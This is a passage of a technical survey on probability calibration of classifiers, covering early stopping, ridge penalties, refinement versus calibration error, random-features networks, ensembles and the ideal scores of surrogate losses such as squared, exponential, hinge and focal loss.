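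Their "calibration error" is the average squared difference between the reported and true probability for each input. Requiring this error to be small is stricter than requiring calibration, which only means that the probabilities are right on average among inputs given the same probability. The classifier of length 1 in the worked example is almost perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are typically off by about 23 percentage points because it points in the wrong direction. An early-stopped classifier that meets the stricter requirement is also calibrated. A fully trained classifier meets neither requirement, since its confidence approaches 1 and its ECE approaches its error rate, which is 32% in the worked example.

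Early stopping can also improve accuracy. For a class of problems in which only a few features matter, Wu and colleagues proved that any rule that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving that bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, polynomially many examples are enough to reach a small excess error.

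Knowing when to stop is hard because the rule in the proof requires the true weights. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) have the same problem in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*. They study two Gaussian clouds of inputs, one for each class, with some labels flipped at random, and stop when the learned vector is four times as long as the ideal one. For several kinds of feature variances, no method's error can fall faster with more data than this one's. But Buna and colleagues describe this as an existence result, not a usable algorithm. The result also covers only the predicted labels, not the probabilities. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the true probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but a logistic classifier's predicted probability goes outside that range for inputs far from the boundary.

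*A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) computes a stopping time from the training data, but its method is suited to models with fewer parameters than examples. For overparameterized classifiers, the practical choice is to monitor the log loss on held-out data. This may mean stopping before the error rate reaches its lowest point. Stopping rules based on refinement error try to avoid this conflict.

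An explicit penalty on large weights also keeps them finite, and Wu and colleagues compared this penalty with early stopping. If the strength of the penalty is matched to the stopping time, the two weight vectors point within 45 degrees of each other, and the early-stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. These bounds hold at every stopping time and for any smooth convex loss, but they are too loose to transfer a calibration result from one method to the other. If the penalised classifier's confidence is 0.73, the confidence of an early-stopped one with the same direction could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.97.

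The match can become much closer late in training. If the data are separable and the examples nearest the boundary span all the directions in which the data vary, the distance between suitably matched vectors shrinks to zero, even though both vectors grow without bound. Without the spanning condition, the distance can instead grow without bound, as Wu and colleagues show with an example of only two data points.

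### Training scores, test scores and the rarer class

Separable training data cannot show overconfidence, because every prediction on them is correct. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) worked out how scores on training data differ from scores on new data. They too study two Gaussian clouds, one with fewer examples, and scale the weights of the maximum-margin rule to length 1.

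On new inputs, the scores of each class follow a bell curve, and the overlap between the two curves causes errors. The training scores follow the same curves, except that every example that would have scored below the margin is moved up to exactly the margin. The rule produces these shifts by fitting chance patterns in the features. The average squared shift over all examples is at most κ(1 − c²), where κ is the number of features per example and c is the alignment, so a larger κ allows larger shifts.

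This effect is worse for the rarer class. Shifting the scores of a small class uses little of the total allowed shift, so the rule with the largest margin places its boundary closer to that class. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and 15% of examples in the rarer class, more than half of that class's training scores were moved to the margin. In new data, examples from the rarer class are the most likely to fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

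Lyu and colleagues found the same cut-off bell curves in three real data sets: gene activity in single cells, image features from a neural network, and a language model's features of film reviews. The film review data had 768 features and 6,377 examples, so κ was only 0.12, but only 2% of the examples belonged to the rarer class. Training data for monitors is similarly imbalanced when it has only a few examples of rare behaviour.

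A common remedy for class imbalance changes the offset of the scores, but not the direction of the weights, to move the boundary away from the rarer class until both classes have the same error rate. In simulations with this correction, calibration still got worse as the classes became more unequal in size. The weights had a fixed length, so divergence can't be the cause, but the correction itself contributes. An input on the new boundary has a logit of 0, so the classifier reports 50%. Under the Gaussian model, the true probability of the rarer class there equals its share of the data, which might be 10%. Temperature scaling can't fix this error, because dividing a logit of 0 by any number leaves it at 0, but Platt scaling can because it also fits an offset.

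## Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights

In practice, people rarely fit logistic regression on log loss alone. They usually add a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, which statisticians call a ridge penalty, and minimise

average log loss + (λ/2) × (length of w)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Even perfectly separable data then have a finite best weight vector, much as if training had stopped early. As λ grows, the classifier typically goes from overconfident through calibrated to underconfident.

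### How the penalty shrinks the logits

If all weights are zero, the log loss is 0.693 and the penalty is zero. The best weights can't have a higher total, so their penalty can't exceed 0.693 and their length can't exceed 1.18/√λ. That limit is 11.8 when λ = 0.01 and 1.18 when λ = 1.

Suppose a classifier has a single feature, which is either +1 or −1. The sign of the feature matches the label in all ten training examples but in only 84% of new cases. Without a penalty, the weight would grow forever. The penalty stops it at the point where the pull of the training examples, σ(−w), equals the opposing pull of the penalty, λw.

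| λ | Weight | Reported probability | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

A penalty of 0.1 calibrates this classifier, but the ten training examples don't determine that value, because they would look the same if the feature were right 99% of the time.

A ridge classifier always looks underconfident on its own training data, even when it is overconfident on new cases. At the minimum of the penalized loss, scaling the weights up slightly would still lower the training log loss, and only the penalty prevents this. A temperature fitted to the training data would therefore make the logits larger and partly undo the penalty.

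### Confidence level and expertise level

With many features, the penalty also changes the direction of the weight vector. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues separate the two effects in a model with two equally common classes, whose inputs form Gaussian clouds with the same shape but different centres.

This analysis describes a linear classifier by two numbers. The classifier's confidence level, R, is the standard deviation of its logits within a class, which equals the length of the weight vector if the features are independent with variance 1. Its expertise level, a, is the distance between the average logits of the two classes divided by R, which measures how well the classifier separates them. Lengthening the weight vector without changing its direction raises R but leaves a unchanged.

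The condition for calibration follows in three steps:

1. Divide each logit by R to get a standardised score s. In the positive class, s follows a bell curve with mean a/2 and standard deviation 1. In the negative class the mean is −a/2.
2. The height of the first curve at s, divided by the height of the second, is e^(as). The classes are equally common, so this ratio is the true odds, and the true probability is σ(as).
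3. The classifier reports σ(Rs). The two probabilities agree at every score exactly when R = a.

A classifier is therefore calibrated when its confidence level R equals its expertise level a, overconfident when R is larger than a, and underconfident when R is smaller. With an expertise level of 2, the classifier labels 84% of inputs correctly whatever its confidence level. The table gives results for one input with a standardised score of 1, along with the average log loss over all inputs.

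| Confidence level | Reported probability at score 1 | True probability at score 1 | Average log loss, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.356 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.432 |

Dividing the logits by R/a makes the two levels equal, so temperature scaling calibrates this model perfectly. With unequal classes, the correction again needs an offset.

### Splitting the log loss

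Suppose the classifier reports 0.98 for a group of inputs of which 88% are positive. Its average log loss on them is 0.487. If it reported 0.88 instead, the loss would be 0.367, because the labels in the group would still be uncertain. The difference of 0.120 is the cost of reporting the wrong probability. Averaged over all inputs, this cost is the calibration error, and the loss that remains is the refinement error:

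log loss = calibration error + refinement error

Unlike the ECE, this calibration error measures miscalibration in units of log loss, so it penalises unwarranted near-certainty much more heavily.

Remapping a model's probabilities cannot bring the loss below the refinement error. Berta and colleagues use this fact to estimate the calibration and refinement errors without bins, for any proper loss and any number of classes. They fit a correction to the probabilities, then take the remaining loss as an estimate of the refinement error and the drop in loss as an estimate of the calibration error. If the correction is too simple to remove all of the calibration error, the remainder ends up in the refinement estimate.

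In the Gaussian model, the refinement error depends only on the expertise level, so all three classifiers in the table above have a refinement error of 0.356. The calibrated classifier has no other loss, and the other two have calibration errors of 0.051 and 0.076.

### Why the two errors favour different penalties

A ridge penalty affects expertise as well as confidence. When the penalty is strong, all logits stay small and all training examples influence the weights about equally. When it is weak, the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have most of the influence, so the weight vector points in a different direction. Refinement error is lowest at the penalty that gives the highest expertise, which may differ from the penalty that makes confidence equal to expertise and so brings calibration error to zero.

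Berta and colleagues calculated both levels in the proportional limit, assuming that the features are uncorrelated within each class and that the class centres are random. They checked one case, with κ = 0.5 and a best possible error rate of 10%, by fitting classifiers to 2,000 simulated examples 50 times, and the results closely matched the theory. In this case, the penalty with the lowest log loss was a compromise that minimised neither calibration error nor refinement error. Choosing the penalty with the lowest refinement error and then rescaling the weights gave a log loss 2% lower.

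The size of this gain depends on how the useful information is spread over the features. Berta and colleagues treat a sweep over penalties as a learning curve and ask which error reaches its minimum earlier:

- If most features are about equally informative, calibration error does so for almost all values of κ and all levels of difficulty. They observe the same order when training image classifiers.
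- If a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum earlier. They suggest this may be the case in genomics and in the study of tissue samples.
- If the features range widely from good to bad, either order can occur.

Where the two minima are far apart, choosing by refinement error lowers the log loss by up to 25%.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

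The same idea applies to any model trained in steps. Practitioners usually keep the version with the lowest log loss on validation data (examples held out for such choices). Berta and colleagues instead fit a temperature to the validation data after every pass over the training set, and keep the version with the lowest validation loss after this correction. That version may be badly overconfident before the temperature corrects it.

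They tested the method on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They trained each network ten times per data set, with 300 passes each time. The table gives average results on test images. All models received temperature scaling at the end, so only the stopping rule differs.

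| Network and data | Log loss, stopped on log loss | Log loss, stopped on refinement | ECE, stopped on log loss | ECE, stopped on refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
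| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The improvement of about 3% on CIFAR-100 is well outside the margin of error, but there is no real difference on SVHN. The ECE is low in all cases because temperature scaling corrects most of the miscalibration, whichever version it is applied to. The new stopping rule mainly improves how well the model separates the classes.

The results on tables that mix numbers and categories are similar but noisier. Berta and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, a simple neural network and a more elaborate one on 196 data sets. Stopping on refinement lowered the log loss on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples. The benefit was unclear on smaller ones, probably because a few hundred validation examples are too few to compare many versions of a model reliably.

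In the Gaussian model, the error rate and the refinement error both depend only on expertise, so stopping at the lowest error rate should work as well as stopping at the lowest refinement error. But on the tabular data, stopping at the lowest error rate often gave a poor log loss, even after temperature scaling. The error rate only counts predictions on the wrong side of the boundary, so it is a coarse measure on a finite validation set.

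### Tuning the penalty for error rate or for loss

Clarté and colleagues calculated how the penalty changes the calibration gap when the inputs form a single Gaussian cloud. Each label in their model is the sign of a true score plus normal noise. The true scores have standard deviation 1 and the noise has standard deviation τ. If the learned weight vector has length R and alignment c, and z is the logit for a reported probability p, then

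gap(p) = p − Φ( (c/R) · z / √(1 − c² + τ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The formula is the same with or without a penalty, because the penalty acts only through R and c.

With an alignment of 0.9 and a noise level of 0.5, predictions of 75% are calibrated if the weight vector's length R is 2.21. They are correct only 63% of the time at twice that length, and 91% of the time at half of it. An extreme penalty shrinks R towards zero, and the gap between confidence and accuracy tends to p − 1, because only an input extremely far from the boundary can then receive a 75% prediction, and its label is almost certain.

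The penalty that removes the gap depends only slightly on p. In this example, the calibrated length for predictions of 90% is 2.33 instead of 2.21. No single length calibrates both predictions, because the logistic model is fitted to labels generated with a different link function.

People usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest error rate or the lowest log loss on validation data. Clarté and colleagues found that the choice between these two measures hardly affects accuracy. At a noise level of 0.5, the two tuned classifiers differed in error rate by about 0.01 percentage points. But the classifier tuned for log loss was much less overconfident in most settings, because making the weight vector too long increases log loss without changing the error rate.

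Tuning for log loss is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because it trades calibration error against refinement error. The classifier tuned for log loss is the more overconfident of the two when examples are plentiful and the labels are noisy, and it becomes mildly underconfident when there are few examples per feature. Tuning for refinement is better for someone who plans to rescale the logits anyway.

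A penalty matched to the distribution of the true weights can still leave the classifier overconfident. Clarté and colleagues tested this with labels from a true logistic model whose weights came from a known normal distribution. With λ = 1, in their scaling, the penalised fit is exactly the most probable weight vector given the data. This classifier was overconfident, and its ECE was higher than that of either tuned classifier, both of which had penalties stronger than 1. Predictions from the most probable weight vector, like those from the unpenalised one, do not include the uncertainty about the true weights.

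Tuning normally requires held-out data. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* instead uses only the training data to give a confidence interval for a ridge classifier's log loss on new cases. Its main result requires bounded features whose number grows more slowly than n^(2/3), which excludes the proportional limit. A second version allows any number of features but requires the norm of the feature vector to stay bounded.

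### The scatter behind a calibrated average

Even a perfectly tuned penalty makes the probabilities right only on average. In the example with an alignment of 0.9, the calibrated classifier's 75% predictions are correct 75% of the time. But the true probability varies among the inputs that receive this prediction, and for about a third of them it lies outside the range from 0.51 to 0.96.

Much of this scatter is unavoidable. Clarté and colleagues compared an unpenalised logistic classifier with the Bayesian classifier, which makes the best possible use of the same data. Among inputs to which the logistic classifier gave the same probability, the Bayesian predictions varied far less than the true probabilities did. The training data do not contain enough information to tell most of these inputs apart.

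Better calibration can also come with worse individual predictions. The classifier tuned for log loss was usually better calibrated than the one tuned for error rate. However, the Bayesian predictions varied more among inputs to which the log-loss classifier gave the same probability than among those the other classifier grouped together. The log-loss classifier therefore gave the same probability to some inputs that could be told apart using the training data.

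### A guarantee for finite samples

The results so far assume Gaussian inputs and, for high-dimensional data, an infinite limit. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a bound for a finite number of examples and inputs of any distribution. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error,

the largest possible average of h(p) × (y − p)

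where p is the reported probability and y is 1 or 0. The function h may take any values between −1 and 1, as long as it never changes faster than p does. It picks out ranges of p in which the errors share a sign, as bins do, but without sharp edges.

The proof uses the fact that training minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty. If a smooth adjustment of the probabilities gives another model that training could have produced, it can lower the training loss by no more than it raises the penalty. The possible reduction is therefore at most about λ, and the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √λ if training finds the exact minimum. On new data, the bound has two more terms, one for the flexibility of the class of models and one for chance variation in the sample.

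The bound requires the class of models to contain every smoothly adjusted version of each member. Linear logistic regression does not meet this condition, because a linear rule with a curved adjustment is no longer linear. Fujisawa and Futami show that the condition holds for certain kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. For the Laplace kernel, a common similarity measure, it holds with one input variable but not with more. They also prove a weaker bound for a wider range of kernels, in which the part due to limited data shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). Neither bound covers the linear classifiers above, so neither conflicts with the overconfidence that Clarté and colleagues found.

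Even where the bound applies, it is loose. For the Laplace kernel with squared loss and functions of size at most 1, it is

√λ + 30/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With λ = 0.01, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 this comes to 0.41, and a million examples lower it to 0.13. For log loss, the first term also grows with the size of the logit function. If that size can reach 10, the same penalty gives a first term of 1, which is no guarantee at all because the smooth calibration error can never exceed 1.

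In Fujisawa and Futami's simulations, kernel logistic regression with an extreme penalty reported a probability close to the label's overall frequency for every input, and its smooth calibration error was close to zero.

Smooth calibration error can also miss severe underconfidence. When its confidence level is reduced to 0.01, the Gaussian classifier with an expertise level of 2 still labels 84% of inputs correctly, but nearly all its probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51. Its smooth calibration error is below 0.01 because h can barely change over such a narrow range. The classifier is badly underconfident by the definition of calibration that requires the right frequency at every p, since its predicted labels have about 50% confidence and 84% accuracy.

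## A two-layer network whose width can be varied

In plain logistic regression, adding parameters means adding input dimensions, so either could cause the overconfidence that grows with κ. Separating the two requires a classifier whose number of parameters can grow while the data stay the same. The random features model, a simplified neural network, is one of the few such classifiers whose calibration can be calculated.

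### The random features model

The network has two layers. Each unit in the first, or hidden, layer computes a weighted sum of the input features, using its own random weights, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Training leaves these weights unchanged and fits only the second layer, which has one weight per hidden unit and combines their outputs into a logit. The second layer is therefore an ordinary logistic regression on the hidden units' outputs.

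The network's width is its number of hidden units, and κ is the width divided by the number of training examples. Adding hidden units raises κ without changing the inputs, the labels or the number of examples.

*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) calculates this network's calibration in the proportional limit, where the width, the input dimension and the number of examples all grow in fixed ratios. Its main example has two training examples per input dimension. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a logistic model with signal strength 1 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the true logit. The labels are so random that even predictions made with the true weights would be wrong 33.2% of the time.

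The theory describes infinitely large networks, so Clarté and colleagues also ran simulations with 200 input dimensions and averaged the results over 30 runs. At that size there are 400 training examples, and κ = 1 means 400 hidden units.

### Replacing the hidden units with Gaussian features

The theory for logistic regression assumes Gaussian features, but the outputs of the hidden units aren't Gaussian. The activation function in the main example is erf, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1. Two facts make it possible to replace these outputs with Gaussian features:

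- The logit is a sum of many small contributions, one from each hidden unit. Such a sum follows a bell curve even if the individual contributions do not. Its behaviour then depends only on its variance and its correlation with the true logit.
- Each hidden unit's output splits into a part proportional to its weighted sum of the inputs and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the inputs. The remainder is an exact function of the input, but across many units with random weights it acts like independent noise.

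For erf, the output is about 0.65 times the weighted sum, plus a remainder with standard deviation 0.20. By earlier theorems, training on Gaussian features with these proportions gives, in the limit, the same error rate and calibration as training on the real outputs.

The replacement also shows how a narrow network loses information about the input. If there are fewer hidden units than input dimensions, their outputs can't contain all of that information, and the noise hides some of what they do contain. Clarté and colleagues' formula for this loss of information gives the following values for the main example.

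| κ | Hidden units per input dimension | Share of the true logit's variance hidden from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 26% |
| 1 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 10 | 1% |

The calibration gap again depends on two numbers. One is R, the standard deviation of the network's logits, and the other is c, their correlation with the true logits. With z the logit for a reported probability p,

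gap(p) = p − E[ σ( (c/R) · z + √(1 − c² + 0.25) · Z ) ]

where Z is a standard normal random number and 0.25 is the variance of the label noise. With a correlation of 0.5, predictions of 75% are calibrated if R is about 0.42. If R is 2, they are correct only 56% of the time.

### Overconfidence peaks and then declines

Clarté and colleagues measured the gap at a reported probability of 75% as the network grew wider, with almost no penalty on large weights. The gap peaked around the separation threshold, where the network can first fit every training label, and then fell. Its peak was 0.25, the highest possible value, meaning that predictions of 75% were correct only half the time. The same pattern appeared at reported probabilities of 60%, 90% and 95%.

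In this example, Candès and Sur's formula, applied to the Gaussian features, puts the threshold near κ = 0.46, where the network has slightly fewer hidden units than input dimensions. Below the threshold, the best weights are finite, but their norm grows as κ approaches it, for the same reasons as in plain logistic regression.

The Gaussian features suggest that further width can help by letting the network memorise wrong labels with less damage to its other predictions. A network can fit a mislabelled training example through the noise in that example's features. With many hidden units, this noise has little in common with the noise in another example's features, so fitting the label hardly affects new inputs. If training shifts every training logit by about δ in this way, the shifts together add a random error of about δ/√κ to the logit of a new input. This error is as large as the shifts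 at κ = 1 and a tenth as large at κ = 100.

In this model, calibration is worst at an intermediate number of parameters, so adding parameters beyond that point can make the classifier less overconfident without any change in the data.

Clarté and colleagues found no such peak in the calibration curves when they used ten examples per input dimension and no added noise. They changed the amount of data and the noise together, so we can't tell from this comparison which change removed the peak.

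### How small a penalty produces the decline

The decline seems to contradict the earlier result that unpenalised weights grow without bound whenever the data are separable. Given that result, the curve should rise to 0.25 at the threshold and stay there.

The explanation is probably that the penalty was small but not zero. Clarté and colleagues label the curve as the limit of a vanishing penalty and don't state the value they used to compute it, but in their appendices they use λ = 10⁻⁴ for other calculations on the same model, including one in the same setting.

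A simplified case shows how a fixed penalty can produce a decline. Suppose every training example has the same margin when the weight vector has length 1. The best length under a ridge penalty is then as follows.

| Margin at length 1 | Best length, λ = 10⁻⁴ | Best length, λ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 29 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |

Just above the separation threshold, the network can barely separate the data, so its margin is tiny and its weights need a very large norm to reach a low loss. A wider network separates the data with a larger margin and needs a smaller norm, so at any fixed penalty λ it is less confident on new inputs. But reducing λ increases the norm at every width, and the norm goes to infinity as λ goes to zero.

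The height of the curve beyond the threshold therefore depends on the penalty, or in practice on when training stops. A wide network trained for long enough without a penalty would still become as overconfident as possible. But Clarté and colleagues also found a peak when they tuned the penalty at each width, so the decline is not only an effect of choosing a tiny penalty.

### Tuning the penalty at each width

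The error rate of the nearly unpenalised network also peaks around the separation threshold and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. Tuning the penalty for the lowest error rate removes this peak, so accuracy improves steadily with width. However, the calibration gap still peaks, and the network stays overconfident at every width.

Tuning for the lowest log loss gives better calibrated predictions at a slightly higher error rate. But the predictions now go from overconfident to underconfident as the network gets wider, so someone who tested only one width could conclude that tuning for loss causes overconfidence, underconfidence or neither.

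Clarté and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Rescaling the logits after training avoids it.

### Three corrections compared

Temperature scaling was the most practical of the corrections. It reduced the gap at 75% to around 0.1 percentage points and removed the peak at the separation threshold. The result was almost the same whether the penalty had been tuned for error rate or for loss. Tuning for error rate and then scaling therefore gave very good calibration and the lowest error rate of the practical methods.

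It also gave more informative probabilities. Among inputs with the same reported probability, the predictions of the best possible Bayesian classifier varied less after this combination than after tuning for loss and then scaling. The variation still increased near the separation threshold. Temperature scaling removed the peak in the average error but couldn't restore distinctions between inputs that the trained network had lost.

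Instead of minimising log loss, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on held-out data. The two methods gave very similar temperatures for image classifiers, but matching confidence to accuracy did clearly better in some synthetic problems, depending on the function that generated the labels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that there is surprisingly little theory about temperature scaling given how widely it is used.

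**Empirical Bayes** needs no held-out data. It treats the second-layer weights as random draws from a normal distribution whose width is set by λ. For each λ, it calculates the evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights that could have been drawn. The evidence is low when the distribution is too wide, because most of the probability is on weights that fit badly, and when it is too narrow, because the weights that fit well get very little probability. Empirical Bayes chooses the λ with the highest evidence and then averages the network's predictions over all weights, as the Bayesian classifier does.

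In the main example, averaging over weights with the λ that had the most evidence gave a calibration gap very close to zero at every width, the best of all the practical methods. The error rate was about the same as after tuning the penalty for log loss. Averaging alone was not enough for good calibration. When Clarté and colleagues used the λ with the lowest error rate instead, the averaged predictions were also overconfident, and their error rate differed from a single fitted network's by only about 0.00001.

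Averaging over the weights of a large network, as empirical Bayes does, can take too much computation, and the method's good calibration may depend on how well its assumptions match the data. *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression* (Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee, 2023) compares the uncertainty of a Bayesian random features model with the actual error of its most probable weights when predicting numbers. When the width grows much faster than the number of examples, whether the two agree depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. The uncertainty reported by a very wide network can therefore differ from its actual error even with Bayesian averaging.

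The choice of measure also matters for Gaussian processes, a related model. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2022) proved in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* that when the settings maximise the evidence, performance as measured by the evidence improves steadily with the input dimension. However, cross-validation scores, which use held-out data, show double descent.

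**The Laplace approximation** estimates the Bayesian average with less computation. It trains one network and assumes the plausible weights form a bell curve around the trained ones. The bell curve is narrower where the training loss curves more sharply, because small changes to the weights then raise the loss more. The prediction for an input is the sigmoid output averaged over this bell curve.

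Like the scatter in the true logits, this averaging always moves the probability towards one half. A 90% prediction becomes about 87% if its logit has a variance of 1, and about 78% if the variance is 5. In the proportional limit, the variance is the same for every input, so the Laplace approximation works almost like temperature scaling, except that the temperature is set by the curvature of the training loss and can never be below 1.

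The Laplace approximation helps an overconfident network but harms a calibrated one. In the main example, it reduced overconfidence in networks with almost no penalty or a penalty tuned for error rate, but worsened calibration when the penalty was tuned for log loss. With twenty examples per input dimension and labels that were much less random, it made all sufficiently wide networks underconfident under all three penalties. Clarté and colleagues consider the method unreliable because it does not check the resulting confidence against actual outcomes.

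Some of these comparisons are better established than others. The equations for a single trained network and for temperature scaling rely on existing proofs. Empirical Bayes had no complete proof, so Clarté and colleagues analysed a message-passing algorithm that researchers expect to give the same answer. Their formula for the curvature in the Laplace approximation is a conjecture, although it closely matched simulations with 256 input dimensions.

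### Ensembles of wide networks

Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points, average their predictions and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the average may be wrong. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses such ensembles for random features models that predict numbers. Each member has its own random hidden layer, but all train on the same data.

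If every member has more hidden units than there are training examples and there is no penalty, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide network. With a small penalty λ, the predictions differ by an amount at most proportional to λ. A finite ensemble also has about the same error as a single network with the same total number of hidden units. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, when the penalty is tuned, a single network is at least as good as any ensemble that divides the same number of hidden units among its members.

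The average prediction of the members equals that of the infinitely wide network, so their disagreement measures how much a prediction would change if the network were wider. This is a different question from how likely the prediction is to be wrong. With Gaussian features, the variance between members is

(Gaussian process uncertainty at the input) × (a constant for the data set) / (width − examples − 1)

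The first factor is a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, so the disagreement shows which inputs are more uncertain than others. But the size of the disagreement depends on the width. With the same 400 training examples, widening the members from 800 to 4,000 hidden units would reduce the variance about ninefold. An ensemble of extremely wide members would agree almost perfectly about every input, including those it gets wrong.

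With more realistic features, even the ranking of inputs by uncertainty can be wrong. Dern and colleagues trained ensemble members with 200 hidden units on six data points, using ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. The members' disagreement across inputs followed a substantially different pattern from the Bayesian uncertainty. The Gaussian replacement therefore works for averages over many inputs in very large networks, such as the calibration gap, but can mislead about how uncertain a finite network should be about a particular input.

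### What a fixed hidden layer leaves out

Real networks train their hidden layers too, and much of their accuracy comes from the features they learn. Clarté and colleagues list the lack of feature learning as a main limitation of their analysis. Width also has an unusually limited role in their model. In the proportional limit, the nonlinear part of each hidden unit acts as noise, so a wider network can recover more of the input but can't learn a more complicated rule. A linear rule is enough for their examples, where the true rule is linear, but not for classifying photographs.

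Existing theories of networks that learn their features address other questions. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) gives exact results for the features and accuracy of a two-layer network after one large training step on its hidden layer. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) studies Bayesian two-layer networks in the proportional limit. Their hidden units learn, but their average predictions keep the same form as an infinitely wide network's, with an adjusted temperature. This theory doesn't cover networks close to the threshold for fitting all the data, where the random features model is most overconfident.

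An older experiment suggests that a similar peak can still appear when every layer is trained. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) varied the width of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 after randomly changing 10% of the labels. Test error and test log loss both showed double descent as width increased, and averaging over several approximate Bayesian models reduced the effect. But log loss combines calibration error with refinement error, so a peak in log loss could come from worse classification alone.

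## Classifiers trained with losses other than log loss

The classifiers so far all minimise log loss. Many others minimise a different surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function used in place of the error rate because the error rate is too hard to minimise directly. For each input, a loss's ideal score is the one that gives the lowest average loss at the label's true probability. A flexible enough model trained on unlimited data would reach this score. For log loss, it is the logarithm of the true odds, which the sigmoid converts to the true probability. Other losses have different ideal scores, which the sigmoid converts to wrong probabilities regardless of the ratio of parameters to examples.

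### The ideal scores of five losses

Suppose an input's label y is +1 with true probability q and −1 otherwise, and the classifier gives the input a score f. The ideal score is the f that minimizes the expected loss over the two labels.

Log loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f is the classifier's score. If the label is +1 with probability q, the slope of the average loss with respect to f is σ(f) − q, where σ is the logistic function. The average loss is therefore lowest when σ(f) = q. For q = 0.8, the ideal score is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

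Squared loss is (y − f)². If the label y is 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, the average loss is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)(1 + f)², which is lowest at f = 2q − 1. For q = 0.8, this gives a score of 0.6. The correct formula for converting the score to a probability is (1 + f)/2, which recovers 0.8. The sigmoid would give 0.65.

Exponential loss, e^(−yf), comes from boosting, which adds up the votes of many simple classifiers, each concentrating on the training examples that the earlier ones got wrong. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) showed that AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, lowers this loss one classifier at a time. The average loss, qe^(−f) + (1 − q)e^f, is smallest when e^(2f) equals the true odds, so the ideal score is half the log-odds. For q = 0.8, that score is 0.69, which the sigmoid turns into 0.67.

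Hinge loss, the loss of support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − yf). If the positive label has probability q, the average loss for scores f between −1 and 1 is 1 + (1 − 2q)f. With q = 0.8, it falls from 1.6 at f = −1 to 0.4 at f = 1. Beyond f = 1, the loss on the positive label stays at zero while the loss on the negative label keeps growing, so the average rises. The minimum is at f = 1 for every q between one half and 1.

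Focal loss is a variant of log loss, mainly for image classifiers and object detectors. It multiplies −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true label, by a power of (1 − p), so examples that the model already gets right count for less. With an exponent of 2, setting the slope of the average to zero gives

true odds = p/(1 − p) × g(1 − p)/g(p), where g(p) = (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) ln p

and p is now the reported probability of the positive label. For a report of 0.627, the reported odds are 1.68 and the second factor is 2.39, so the true odds are about 4. A model that minimises focal loss perfectly therefore reports about 0.63 when the truth is 0.8.

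The table gives the probability that the sigmoid produces from each ideal score, at three true probabilities.

| Loss | Ideal score at 0.8 | True 0.6 | True 0.8 | True 0.95 | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | σ(f) |
| Squared | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.71 | (1 + f)/2 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.81 | σ(2f) |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | none |
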